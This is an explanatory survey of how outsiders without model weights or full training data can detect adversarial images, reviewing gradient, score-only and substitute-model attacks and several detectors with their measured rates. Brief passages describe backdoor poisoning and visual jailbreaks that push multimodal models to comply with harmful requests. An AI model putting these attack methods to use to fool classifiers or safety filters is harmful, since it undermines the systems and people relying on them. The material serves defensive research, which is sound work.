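# Detecting adversarial inputs without access to model internals or full training data

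## What is an adversarial input, and who has to detect one from outside?

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The change is usually slight. A person still recognises what an altered photograph shows, while an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into fixed classes) puts it in the wrong class. Much of the literature calls such an input an "adversarial example". Researchers showed the effect on spam filters in 2004 and on deep neural networks for images in 2013, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) recount in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

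A detector is a procedure that scores each input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Most published detectors need the model's weights, its internal activations or its whole training set. People outside the organisation that built the model often lack some or all of these, so they need other methods.

### The definition

In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph. They had computed the noise from GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), GoogLeNet labelled the original photograph "panda" and the altered one "gibbon". The noise changed each colour value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store.

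In symbols, x is the clean input, δ the perturbation, and

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

is the adversarial input, provided that the model's answer to x′ differs from its answer to x. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make. There are several ways to measure the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change. A common budget for images is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which means that no pixel value moves by more than 8 of its 255 steps.

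Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why a small perturbation can change a model's output substantially. A linear model multiplies the input by a weight vector w, so a perturbation δ adds w·δ to the output. An attacker who moves every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. This increase grows with n, while the change to each value stays at ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. They argue that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

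The small budget is a research convention, and real attackers do not always keep to it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing webpages that had set aside 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial inputs among them. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation. The vast majority of experimental figures in this field are for computed perturbations, and a high detection rate on those may be a poor guide to how well a detector catches simple edits such as a cropped logo.

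### The attacks that recur

Many attacks follow the gradient, which measures how the model's error changes with each part of the input. Attackers normally need the model's weights to compute it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss (the measure of error the developer minimised in training), θ is the weights and y is the correct label. The attack moves every pixel value up or down by the full ε, whichever raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong.

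The basic iterative method (BIM), from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), repeats the FGSM step many times at a smaller size and clips the result after each step to keep it within ε of the original. In that paper's experiments, each step changed each pixel value by 1. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works almost the same way but starts from a random point within ε of the original and may restart from others. One experiment in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used 100,000 starting points for each image. PGD has become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

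Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W), from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), searches for the smallest change to an input that still causes an error, whereas FGSM quickly computes a change of a fixed size. C&W minimises ‖x′ − x‖ + c·L(x′), where L is low once the model gives a wrong answer and the constant c sets the balance between the two terms. This takes much more computation than FGSM and leaves less for a detector to find.

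An attacker without the weights can still find adversarial inputs. The Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) needs only the scores, meaning the model's confidence in each class. At each step, the attacker picks a square patch at a random position, shifts its colours as far as the limit ε allows, and keeps the change if the scores move towards an error. Against ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, at ε = 0.05, the attack had a failure rate of 0.0% on 1,000 test images and needed an average of 73 queries, with a median of 11.

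Keeping a model's weights and scores secret does not prevent gradient-based attacks. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that uses only the labels the target model returns. The attacker has the target label a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit, and trains a substitute model on those labels. The attacker then shifts the inputs in directions that change the substitute's output, has the target label the new inputs, and trains the substitute again. After several rounds, the attacker runs an ordinary gradient-based attack on the substitute and sends the resulting inputs to the target. A classifier hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports a refined version that needed 800 label queries, after which classifiers on Amazon's and Google's platforms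 misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the inputs.

### Two meanings of "black-box"

Vassilev and colleagues call an attack "white-box" if the attacker knows everything about the system, "black-box" if the attacker knows little more than its answers, and "gray-box" if the attacker's knowledge is somewhere in between. Papers on detection often use the same terms for what the defender knows. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) call their detector completely black-box because it never uses the classifier under attack. They tested it on seven attacks, and in six of them the attacker had white-box access.

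An attacker can have much more access to a model than the defender does. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) considers a firm that runs a licensed model without access to its internals, while the attacker, who is the model's owner or someone working with the owner, has all the weights. The term "black-box detection" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which party lacks access.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the detector. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) separates attackers with no, limited or perfect knowledge of it. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and tries to defeat both the detector and the model at once.

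### Access and data

Two scales describe a defender's position: what the defender can observe of the model at work, and how much data the defender holds.

| Scale | Level | What the defender has | What the defender can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Input only | The image, text or file itself | Examine its statistics, or pass it through some other model |
| Access | Label | The model's final answer | Compare the answers to an input and to altered copies of it |
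| Access | Scores | The confidence in each class | Measure how far the confidence moves |
| Access | Query record | Who sent which inputs, in what order | Look for long runs of near-identical queries |
| Access | Hardware signals | Power draw or electromagnetic emissions of the device | Compare one run with runs on clean inputs |
| Access | Weights | The whole model | Compute gradients and activations, and stage attacks |
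| Data | None | No clean examples | Apply fixed rules and borrowed thresholds |
| Data | 50 to 200 clean examples | A reference set | Build or calibrate a detector, roughly |
| Data | One participant's share | Local training data, perhaps lopsided | Learn what is normal locally |
| Data | Everything | The full training set | Learn what is normal for every class |

The access levels are not strictly ordered. A device owner can have the hardware signals and the label but not the scores, and a company that hosts a model for others can have both the query record and the weights.

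The first case is an auditor who reaches a model through an API, the interface that outside programs use to send inputs to a hosted system. The auditor gets a label for each input and perhaps the scores. The provider holds the query record, the hardware and the weights, and the auditor sees them only where a law or contract grants access. The auditor's data are the clean examples he or she can collect, which may number a few dozen.

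A firm with a licensed binary has a different kind of access. In Paul and Zuzak's setting, the model's owner ships it as compiled code on a small dedicated device and promises no further help. A carmaker's supplier that builds a vendor's vision software into a driver-assistance camera would be such a firm. The firm sees inputs and outputs but cannot read the weights. Because it owns the circuit board, it can put a resistor in the power line and record the voltage drop each time the model runs. It can also make a set of normal recordings by running its own clean inputs.

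The third case is a participant in federated learning, in which several parties train one shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to the participants. Each trains it further on its own data and returns an update to the weights, and the server combines the updates into a new shared model. A participating hospital therefore has the full weights but has never seen the other hospitals' scans. If its own patients are mostly elderly, the distribution of its data also differs from that of the other participants.

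The auditor and the hospital lack different things, and giving either of them what the other has would still leave a gap. Paul and Zuzak list several of the usual white-box detectors. Some run the network repeatedly with random units switched off and measure the spread of the answers, some measure the size of the gradient, and some, such as kernel density estimation, measure how far an input's activations lie from those of clean data. An auditor with a million clean images could not use kernel density estimation without access to the activations. The hospital can compute the activations but has only its own records to compare them with, so an ordinary scan from a children's hospital may lie far from all of them and set off a false alarm.

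Methods for outsiders therefore compensate for different kinds of missing access. Krakover and colleagues work with 200 clean images and no access to the classifier, and take their measurements with CLIP, a publicly available model of images and text. Zhou and Patel (2022), in *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks*, assume access to all of a network's weights but only about 50 training images, a situation they say occurs in federated learning and third-party forensics. Whether 50 images are enough depends heavily on the detector. Having the weights partly makes up for the shortage of data, because Zhou and Patel could attack their few images and train the detector on the results. A defender without the weights needs a substitute model to do this, or a detector that learns from clean inputs alone.

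### Poisoned data and backdoors

Attackers submit adversarial inputs to a trained model while it is in use. Vassilev and colleagues call this evasion and distinguish it from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with training by inserting or changing training examples, or by tampering with the model's parameters. Poisoning damages the model itself, so it may give wrong answers even to inputs that nobody has altered.

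A backdoor attack alters both the training data and later inputs. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data, such as a small mark in the corner of an image, and the trained model misclassifies inputs that carry the mark. The attacker creates the weakness that these inputs exploit, whereas FGSM and PGD work on a model that its developer trained honestly.

The distinction between poisoning a model and altering its inputs matters most in federated learning, where a dishonest participant can send the server a harmful update. Screening updates for poisoning does not check whether a scan that later reaches a hospital has been altered.

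### How to measure a detector

The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that do. Suppose a detector gives five clean images the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and four adversarial images the scores 0.35, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. If scores above 0.5 raise an alarm, the detector flags three of the four adversarial images, a detection rate of 75%, and one of the five clean images, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but lowers the detection rate to 50%.

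AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one adversarial and one clean image. The adversarial image scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85.

AUROC depends on the attack as much as on the detector. A simple distance measure that Krakover and colleagues tried before settling on their final method scored 0.94 against FGSM and 0.66 against C&W. AUROC also doesn't show what an operator most needs to know, which is how many attacks the detector catches at a tolerable false-alarm rate. Zhou and Patel report both rates. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and with the attack budget ε known to the defender, their detector caught 79.2%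 of BIM inputs at ε = 16/255, with 1.1% false alarms. It caught 32.3% at 8/255, with 1.5% false alarms, and none at 4/255, although the attack at that budget cut the classifier's accuracy to 6.4%.

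## Can an attack be seen in the input alone?

Some detectors look for statistical traces of a perturbation in the image itself, so a defender can use them without access to the classifier. They work well on attacks that spread noise over the whole image, such as FGSM and PGD, but much less well on attacks that search for the smallest possible change. They may also flag images that are merely noisy or heavily compressed.

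### Why a perturbation leaves a trace

In most photographs, neighbouring pixels have similar values except along the outlines of objects. An FGSM perturbation often changes neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, so at ε = 16/255, two equal neighbours can end up 32 intensity levels apart. People tend to overlook such fine texture, but a program can detect it by adding up the differences between neighbours.

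Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, turns this into a single score. In simplified form it is

T = (sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels) / (sum of squared pixel values)

Corbino attacked a photograph of peppers at ε = 16/255. SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, labelled the original "bell pepper", the FGSM version "doormat" and the PGD version "maraca". FGSM raised T to 4.1–5.0 times its clean value, depending on the formula for the differences, and PGD raised it to 1.9–2.2 times. Corbino also added a smooth wave that changed pixel values by up to 16 steps, the same limit as in the attacks. The wave was so gradual that it changed the difference between neighbouring pixels by less than one step, and T stayed within 1% of its clean value. The score therefore depends on how fine the pattern is, and a large but smooth change can go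 undetected.

One photograph isn't enough to measure a detection rate. A useful threshold has to lie above the scores of nearly all clean pictures, and even among those, a picture of gravel has far more fine detail than a picture of the sky.

### Natural scene statistics

Natural scene statistics are regularities in pixel values that ordinary photographs share. Engineers have long used them to judge a picture's quality when they don't have the original for comparison. *Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Natural Scene Statistics* (Kherchouche, Fezza and colleagues, 2020) applies them to adversarial inputs. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche, 2021) describes the procedure in detail.

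The detector first rescales every pixel by its surroundings:

Î(i, j) = (I(i, j) − μ(i, j)) / (σ(i, j) + c)

Here I is the pixel's value, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation in a 7-by-7 window around it, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The rescaling removes local differences in brightness and contrast. In a clean photograph, a histogram of the rescaled values looks much like a bell curve, and a perturbation changes its shape.

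The detector fits a curve to the histogram and keeps two numbers, the curve's shape and variance. It then multiplies each rescaled value by its neighbour's in each of four directions, and fits a four-parameter curve to each set of products. A support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that learns a boundary between two groups, uses the resulting 18 numbers to label the image clean or adversarial.

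Kherchouche and colleagues trained the SVM on 1,000 clean images and 1,000 PGD images, far more than the 50 or so that Zhou and Patel assume an outsider has. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the 2021 version caught all FGSM, PGD and C&W inputs, with false-alarm rates of 1.9% and 2.0% respectively. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, it caught 98% of C&W inputs and all the others, with a false-alarm rate of 2.3%.

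Aldahdooh and colleagues retested the 2020 detector and got much worse results. On CIFAR-10 it caught 87.59% of FGSM inputs at ε = 8/255 and 99.94% at 16/255, with 6.56% false alarms. On MNIST it caught every FGSM input but only 2.47% of inputs from one version of C&W and 0.01% of inputs from JSMA, an attack that changes only a few pixels.

Different attack settings may account for part of the gap. The 2021 experiments used C&W settings that push the classifier to a confident wrong answer, which takes a larger change to the input. Aldahdooh and colleagues mostly used a setting that stops at any wrong answer, but they also ran a high-confidence version on MNIST with a budget of 128/255, and the detector caught only 5.9% of those inputs. An SVM trained on PGD images learns the patterns that PGD leaves, so it may miss even a large perturbation that leaves different patterns.

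### A4D: asking CLIP whether an image looks damaged

Krakover and colleagues replace hand-made pixel statistics with CLIP. CLIP turns an image or a sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and its developers trained it so that an image and a fitting caption have embeddings that point in similar directions. Although the training concerned what pictures show, faint noise also shifts an image's embedding. The detector, A4D, measures that shift with captions about damage. It works as follows:

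1. The defender takes ten fixed prompts, such as "An image with noise", "An image with corrupted pixels" and "An image with adversarial perturbations", and computes their CLIP embeddings.
2. The defender does the same for 200 clean images and computes the cosine similarity of each image to each prompt. For embeddings a and b this is a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The result is a table of 200 rows and ten columns.
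3. The defender standardises each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the 200 rows vary most. This first principal component, v₁, consists of ten weights, one for each prompt.
5. For a new image, the detector computes the ten similarities, standardises them with the means and deviations from step 3, multiplies each by its weight and adds them up. The sum is the score.

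Suppose the clean images have an average similarity of 0.20 to one prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A new image with a similarity of 0.23 has a standardised value of 3, and if the prompt's weight is 0.3, that prompt adds 0.9 to the score. CLIP itself needs no further training. Krakover and colleagues measured a processing time of 0.0091 seconds per image on one graphics card, excluding the time to load the images.

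The table below gives A4D's AUROC on Tiny-ImageNet for attacks on four image classifiers. AutoAttack combines several attacks. DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as if it were linear and takes the shortest step that would change its answer. The budget was 8/255 for all attacks except C&W and DeepFool, which have no fixed budget.

| Classifier | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | BIM | C&W | DeepFool | Square |
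|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.780 | 0.776 | 0.936 |
| ResNet34 | 0.947 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.963 | 0.863 | 0.856 | 0.956 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.978 | 0.773 | 0.786 | 0.978 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.979 | 0.832 | 0.628 | 0.635 | 0.982 |

Krakover and colleagues first tried a distance measure that uses no prompts. It calculates how far an image's embedding lies from the point that attacks push embeddings towards as their budget grows. This measure has an AUROC of 0.66 on C&W, which A4D beats on three of the classifiers but not on ConvNeXt-Tiny.

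A standard wavelet-based estimate of image noise, made without CLIP, is a more revealing comparison. On FGSM, it matched A4D at 0.996 against Wide ResNet and beat it by 0.996 to 0.947 against ResNet34. On C&W and DeepFool, it was close to guessing, at 0.50 to 0.51 for every classifier. CLIP therefore adds little for an operator who worries only about FGSM. It helps more with attacks that look less like noise, though many errors remain.

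### Is A4D really "zero-shot"?

"Zero-shot" usually means that a method does a task without having seen examples of it. Krakover and colleagues use the term because A4D computes its weights from clean images alone, but they did use attacked images to design it. They chose the prompts by hand, based on how well each performed on a validation set, and the wording matters a great deal. "An image with noise" separates clean from attacked images well for most attacks, while "A noisy image" does so poorly for all of them.

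They also chose PCA over other ways of combining the ten similarities by testing each on clean and attacked images. PCA had an average AUROC of 0.925, against 0.915 for a rule based on the highest similarity, so this choice made little difference. PCA's AUROCs in that comparison are identical to the DeiT-Small results in the table above for all seven attacks, so the DeiT-Small row seems to come from the same images that guided the design. The other three classifiers are a fairer test, but they were tested on the same seven attacks, so the results don't show how well A4D would detect an attack that played no part in choosing the prompts.

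Another difficulty is that the sign of the score is arbitrary. If v₁ is the direction in which clean images vary most, so is −v₁, because reversing every weight leaves the variance unchanged, and software may return either one. With the wrong sign, attacked images get low scores, and an AUROC of 0.95 becomes 0.05. Krakover and colleagues treat high scores as adversarial, but their main text gives no rule for choosing the sign.

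A defender could determine the sign from a single batch of attacked images, but would then no longer be working from clean images alone. Adding artificial noise to the clean images and seeing which way their scores move would probably also work. The defender could also choose the sign that makes most weights positive, since all ten prompts describe damage. This is less reliable if the weights have mixed signs, which is possible because Krakover and colleagues chose the prompts for their low correlations.

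PCA also doesn't guarantee that v₁ is a useful direction. It finds the direction in which clean images differ most from one another, without using any information about attacks. In experiments, attacked images did move along v₁, but a defender should check this again before using A4D on a different kind of image.

### FeatureLens: training on attacked images

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) returns to pixel measurements but uses 51 of them. Nine describe how the image's energy divides between coarse and fine patterns. Thirty-nine describe changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, including a histogram of their directions. Two measure edge density and texture strength, and the last measures how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images. A small classifier then makes the decision. Yang and colleagues tried an SVM, a small neural network and XGBoost, which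 combines many small decision trees.

FeatureLens trains on attacked images. For each type of attack, Yang and colleagues used 3,000 clean and 3,000 adversarial images, 60% of them for training. A defender without the weights would have to attack a substitute model to produce the adversarial images. When trained and tested on the same attack, XGBoost classified between 99.5% and 99.85% of images correctly.

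Accuracy fell on attacks that were new to the detector. XGBoost trained on PGD images correctly classified 91.60% of a C&W test set. Trained on C&W, it correctly classified 89.84% of a test set from DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. The lowest result was 86.17%, for the small neural network trained on C&W and tested on DAmageNet. Yang and colleagues also report averages for unseen attacks, but these include a mixed test set that contains the training attack, which slightly inflates them. They also describe DAmageNet as reserved for testing, yet report results for detectors trained on it.

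The AUROC barely changed, and was still 0.998 in the test from PGD to C&W, where accuracy was only 91.60%. The detector still gave nearly all adversarial images higher scores than clean ones, but its threshold was in the wrong place. Half of the test images were clean, and XGBoost had made almost no errors on clean images in the matched PGD test, so most of the errors were probably missed attacks. That would be about one in six of the adversarial images. A defender could catch many of them by setting the threshold from clean images instead of keeping the one from training.

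FeatureLens's results on C&W are so much better than A4D's that they need explaining. Training on C&W images is one reason, but FeatureLens also did well after training on PGD alone. Its main text doesn't give the settings of the C&W attack or say whether clean and attacked images went through the same resizing and file format. If the processing differed, the 51 measurements could easily pick up that difference instead of the attack.

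The paper also offers a proof that a linear rule can separate clean from adversarial images, but the proof covers only one image and its altered version. It puts a dividing plane halfway between their measurements. Any two different points can be separated this way, so the proof doesn't show that a single plane can separate all clean images from all adversarial ones.

### Why faint perturbations are hardest

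The energy of a perturbation grows with the square of its size. Corbino's FGSM pattern raised T to about 4.1 times its clean value at 16/255, an excess of 3.1. If the pattern kept its shape, the excess would fall to a quarter of that at 8/255, making T about 1.8 times its clean value, and T would be about 1.2 times its clean value at 4/255. The detail in the photograph stays the same as the perturbation shrinks, so the increase in T soon becomes indistinguishable from the ordinary variation between pictures.

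Yang and colleagues found a milder version of this with visual jailbreaks, which are images altered so that a model that reads both pictures and text will comply with harmful requests. FeatureLens's accuracy rose with the attack's budget, from 86.82% of images at 16/255 to 92.41% at 32/255, 94.83% at 64/255 and 98.20% when the attack had no limit.

A perturbation's position may matter as well as its size. Krakover and colleagues compared the edges in each perturbation with the edges in the original image, using 200 images per attack. The edges matched most closely for C&W and DeepFool. A change that follows existing outlines is harder to distinguish from the image's own detail than noise across a clear sky. However, C&W and DeepFool also search for the smallest change that works, and a comparison of seven attacks can't separate the effects of size and position.

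### Ordinary damage can look like an attack

The same measurements respond to many harmless changes. A photograph taken in poor light has random noise across the whole frame, which raises the differences between neighbouring pixels much as FGSM does. JPEG compression works on small square blocks and can leave faint edges between them. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels and alters the statistics of fine detail. Compression and resizing can also remove part of a real perturbation, so they may cause missed attacks as well as false alarms.

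Natural scene statistics are especially prone to this confusion, because engineers developed them to detect poor image quality. A4D's prompts have the same problem. "An image with noise" and "An image with digital distortions" accurately describe many benign images, and "An image that was modified artificially" fits any photograph edited with a filter. Krakover and colleagues themselves attribute A4D's results to CLIP's sensitivity to noise.

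The main experiments compared attacked images with clean ones from the same benchmark, without added noise or compression. Their AUROCs and false-alarm rates are therefore little evidence of performance on pictures from old phones or a rain-covered traffic camera. Krakover and colleagues acknowledge that A4D needs clean images representative of those it will process in use. A defender can collect this reference set from the same cameras, after the same compression and resizing, which should prevent many false alarms. But if those images vary widely in quality, the threshold has to be higher to avoid flagging the worst of them, and more faint attacks will fall below it.

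## Can a model's answers give an attack away?

An outsider can query a model with an input, change the input slightly, for example by blurring it, and query the model again. An ordinary photograph of a cat usually gets the answer "cat" both times, but an adversarial input often gets two different answers. Minimal-change attacks such as C&W and DeepFool tend to leave an input just past the boundary between the right class and a wrong one, where another small change can move it back.

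Some detectors measure this instability. Others leave the input unchanged and compare the model's answer with a second model's, since the attack may not have fooled both.

### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) introduced a method that later papers often use as a baseline. The method uses squeezers, which are simple operations that remove fine detail from an image. One lowers the colour depth. At 5 bits, a pixel value has 32 possible levels instead of 256, so 96 and 99, for example, become the same value. Others smooth the image by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours or by averaging similar patches.

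The defender runs the model on the original image x and on the squeezed copy s(x), and adds up the differences between the two sets of scores:

D = ‖F(x) − F(s(x))‖₁

Here F(x) is the list of scores, one for each class. Suppose a model with three classes gives an attacked image the scores (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and its squeezed copy the scores (0.10, 0.85, 0.05). The total difference is 0.80 + 0.80 + 0 = 1.6, out of a possible 2. A clean image might go from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.88, 0.07, 0.05), a difference of 0.04. With several squeezers, the detector uses the largest difference. The defender needs no second model and can set the threshold from clean images, for example so that 5% of them exceed it.

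Xu and colleagues tested eleven attacks in which the attacker did not know about the detector. A combination of squeezers caught 98% of the adversarial inputs on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), with about 5% false alarms. A follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), gives a detection accuracy for C&W attacks of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10.

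Later tests showed that the method can fail completely on stronger attacks. *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.925 for C&W on ImageNet, but only 0.245 for PGD at ε = 8/255. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models* (Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where feature squeezing caught 96.05% of C&W inputs but no BIM or PGD inputs. The BIM and PGD perturbation budgets in that study were very large, from about 26/255 to 77/255.

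An AUROC below 0.5 means squeezing changed the model's answers less on attacked images than on clean ones. PGD keeps raising the model's error after the label has changed, so its inputs can end up deep inside the wrong class. Squeezing also removes less of a large perturbation. At 5 bits, the levels are about 8 pixel values apart, so rounding usually erases a change of 2 but almost always turns a change of 8 into a full step. Flagging unusually stable inputs instead would catch more of these inputs but miss C&W.

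Feldsar and colleagues could not reproduce the good CIFAR-10 results that Xu and colleagues reported for gradient-based attacks. They suspect this is because they generated their attacks using the network's raw outputs, while Xu and colleagues attacked the network after softmax, the final step that turns raw outputs into scores between 0 and 1. Results also depend heavily on the choice of squeezers. When Feldsar and colleagues selected the settings using one attack at a time, a combined measure of detection and false alarms on CIFAR-10 ranged from 5 to 67 out of 100.

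Feature squeezing therefore has the opposite weakness to the pixel statistics of Corbino or of Kherchouche and colleagues, which respond to strong noise but can miss minimal changes. A defender who runs both should catch a wider range of attacks, but will also have two sources of false alarms.

### If the model returns only a label

Without scores, the defender can see only whether squeezing changes the label. The attacked image in the worked example still raises an alarm, because its label changes. But if squeezing had lowered the top score from 0.90 to 0.52 without changing the label, the defender would see no difference.

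The threshold also becomes coarse. With three squeezers, the number of changed labels is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the defender has only three alarm rules to choose from and may find that none has a tolerable false-alarm rate. Harmless label changes are likely to be common in a model with a thousand classes, some of which are closely related dog breeds. Xu and colleagues measured their detection rates using full scores, so those rates do not carry over to this case.

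Using more altered copies gives a finer measure of how often the label changes. With 50 copies, the share of changed labels can take 51 values. *AEGIS* (2026) lists label changes among the usual measures of instability, along with the variance and entropy of the predictions, which require the model's scores.

### Random perturbations

Huang, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations*, replace squeezing with random noise. The defender adds Gaussian noise η to the input and measures the relative drop in the score of the class c that the model originally chose:

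r = (F_c(x) − F_c(x + η)) / F_c(x)

If the score falls from 0.90 to 0.45, r is 0.5. The defender repeats this m times, typically 50, with fresh noise each time, which takes 51 queries including the original. The detector summarises the 50 results by 17 quantiles, from 10% to 90% in steps of 5 percentage points. An SVM then uses these 17 numbers to classify the input as clean or adversarial.

Huang and colleagues also derive a condition for when the noise should work. Suppose that the boundary between the two classes is flat, passes through the clean image x, and is perpendicular to the perturbation δ. To cross it, the noise must move the adversarial input back by at least ‖δ‖, the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Along that one direction the noise has standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. A single noisy copy therefore crosses the boundary with probability

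p = 1 − Φ(‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The chance that at least one of m copies crosses is 1 − (1 − p)^m. If p is at least 1/m, this chance is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Solving for the size of the perturbation gives

‖δ‖ ≤ κσ, with κ = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/m)

For m = 50, κ is 2.05. If the boundary is flat, the perpendicular case is the worst, because a boundary at any other angle is nearer to the adversarial input.

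On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues used σ = 0.05, so the condition covers perturbations up to a length of about 0.10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack that moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a length of 1.74, about 17 times that limit. Extra queries extend the range very little, since 1,000 copies raise κ only to 3.09, and doubling the original κ to 4.1 would take about 50,000. Increasing σ extends the range in proportion, but the added noise also disturbs the model's answers to clean images.

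The experiments fit the condition fairly well. Detection on CIFAR-10 was reliable up to a length of about 0.1 and then fell steadily. C&W inputs had an average length of 0.29, yet the detector caught 98.7% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5%, probably because C&W stops just past the boundary, leaving its inputs much closer to the boundary than to the clean image. When Huang and colleagues adjusted C&W to raise the model's average confidence in the wrong class from 0.73 to 0.97, a detector trained on BIM images caught 83.7% of the inputs, down from about 95%.

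These figures overstate how well an outsider could detect attacks, for two reasons. The FGSM and BIM attacks on CIFAR-10 had an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.001, about a thirtieth of 8/255. Huang and colleagues also retrained the classifier on noisy images, which only someone who controls the model can do. Without retraining, the detection rate for C&W on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.7% to about 77%.

AUROCs without retraining are a better guide. On ImageNet, repeated noise scored 0.919 for BIM, 0.910 for DeepFool and 0.869 for C&W, compared with 0.461, 0.898 and 0.827 for feature squeezing. Repeated noise helped most with BIM, where feature squeezing failed. However, unlike feature squeezing, the SVM needs attacked images for training. An outsider with no substitute model to attack could make these images with Square, but that would take still more queries.

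*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests whether comparing altered copies of an input improves detection when the model already returns a confidence score. Stability under small perturbations detected PGD inputs better than confidence in all 42 runs at every budget. Confidence alone was worse than guessing because the attack raises it. In the same experiments, detection was better with access to the weights. At a budget of 8/255, a score based on the distance between an input's activations and those of clean data had an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.73 for stability.

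### PID: comparison with a second classifier

Han and colleagues run the examined model once and compare its label with the scores of an auxiliary model. Their Prediction Inconsistency Detector (PID) computes

I = 1 − g_y(x)

where y is the label from the examined model and g_y(x) is the auxiliary model's confidence in that label. Suppose the examined model labels an attacked picture of a cat "frog", and the auxiliary model gives "frog" a confidence of 0.03. The score is 0.97. For a clean picture that the examined model labels "cat" and the auxiliary model gives 0.92 for "cat", the score is 0.08.

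The method depends on the attack failing to fool the auxiliary model in the same way. Han and colleagues used PGD to attack VGG19, a convolutional network (one that applies small filters across the image), and collected images that it misclassified as "airplane". An ordinarily trained ResNet34, also a convolutional network, gave "airplane" high confidence for these images too. Three other models gave it low confidence: a ResNet34 trained on attacked images for robustness, CLIP, and ViT-L/16, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They chose ViT-L/16 as the default auxiliary model.

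The table gives detection AUROCs on ImageNet for attacks on a ResNet50 with ordinary training. "Denoising" is a modified DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The detector compares the classifier's scores for the original and denoised images. The Triangle Attack needs only the classifier's output labels, and VNI-FGSM prepares its inputs on a substitute model.

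| Attack | Feature squeezing | Denoising | PID with ViT-L/16 | PID with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 0.915 | 0.964 | 0.985 | 0.952 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.245 | 0.976 | 0.985 | 0.959 |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 0.901 | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.958 |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 0.321 | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.970 |
| C&W, standard | 0.925 | 0.915 | 0.982 | 0.939 |
| C&W, higher confidence | 0.848 | 0.954 | 0.982 | 0.945 |
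| DeepFool | 0.954 | 0.866 | 0.984 | 0.954 |
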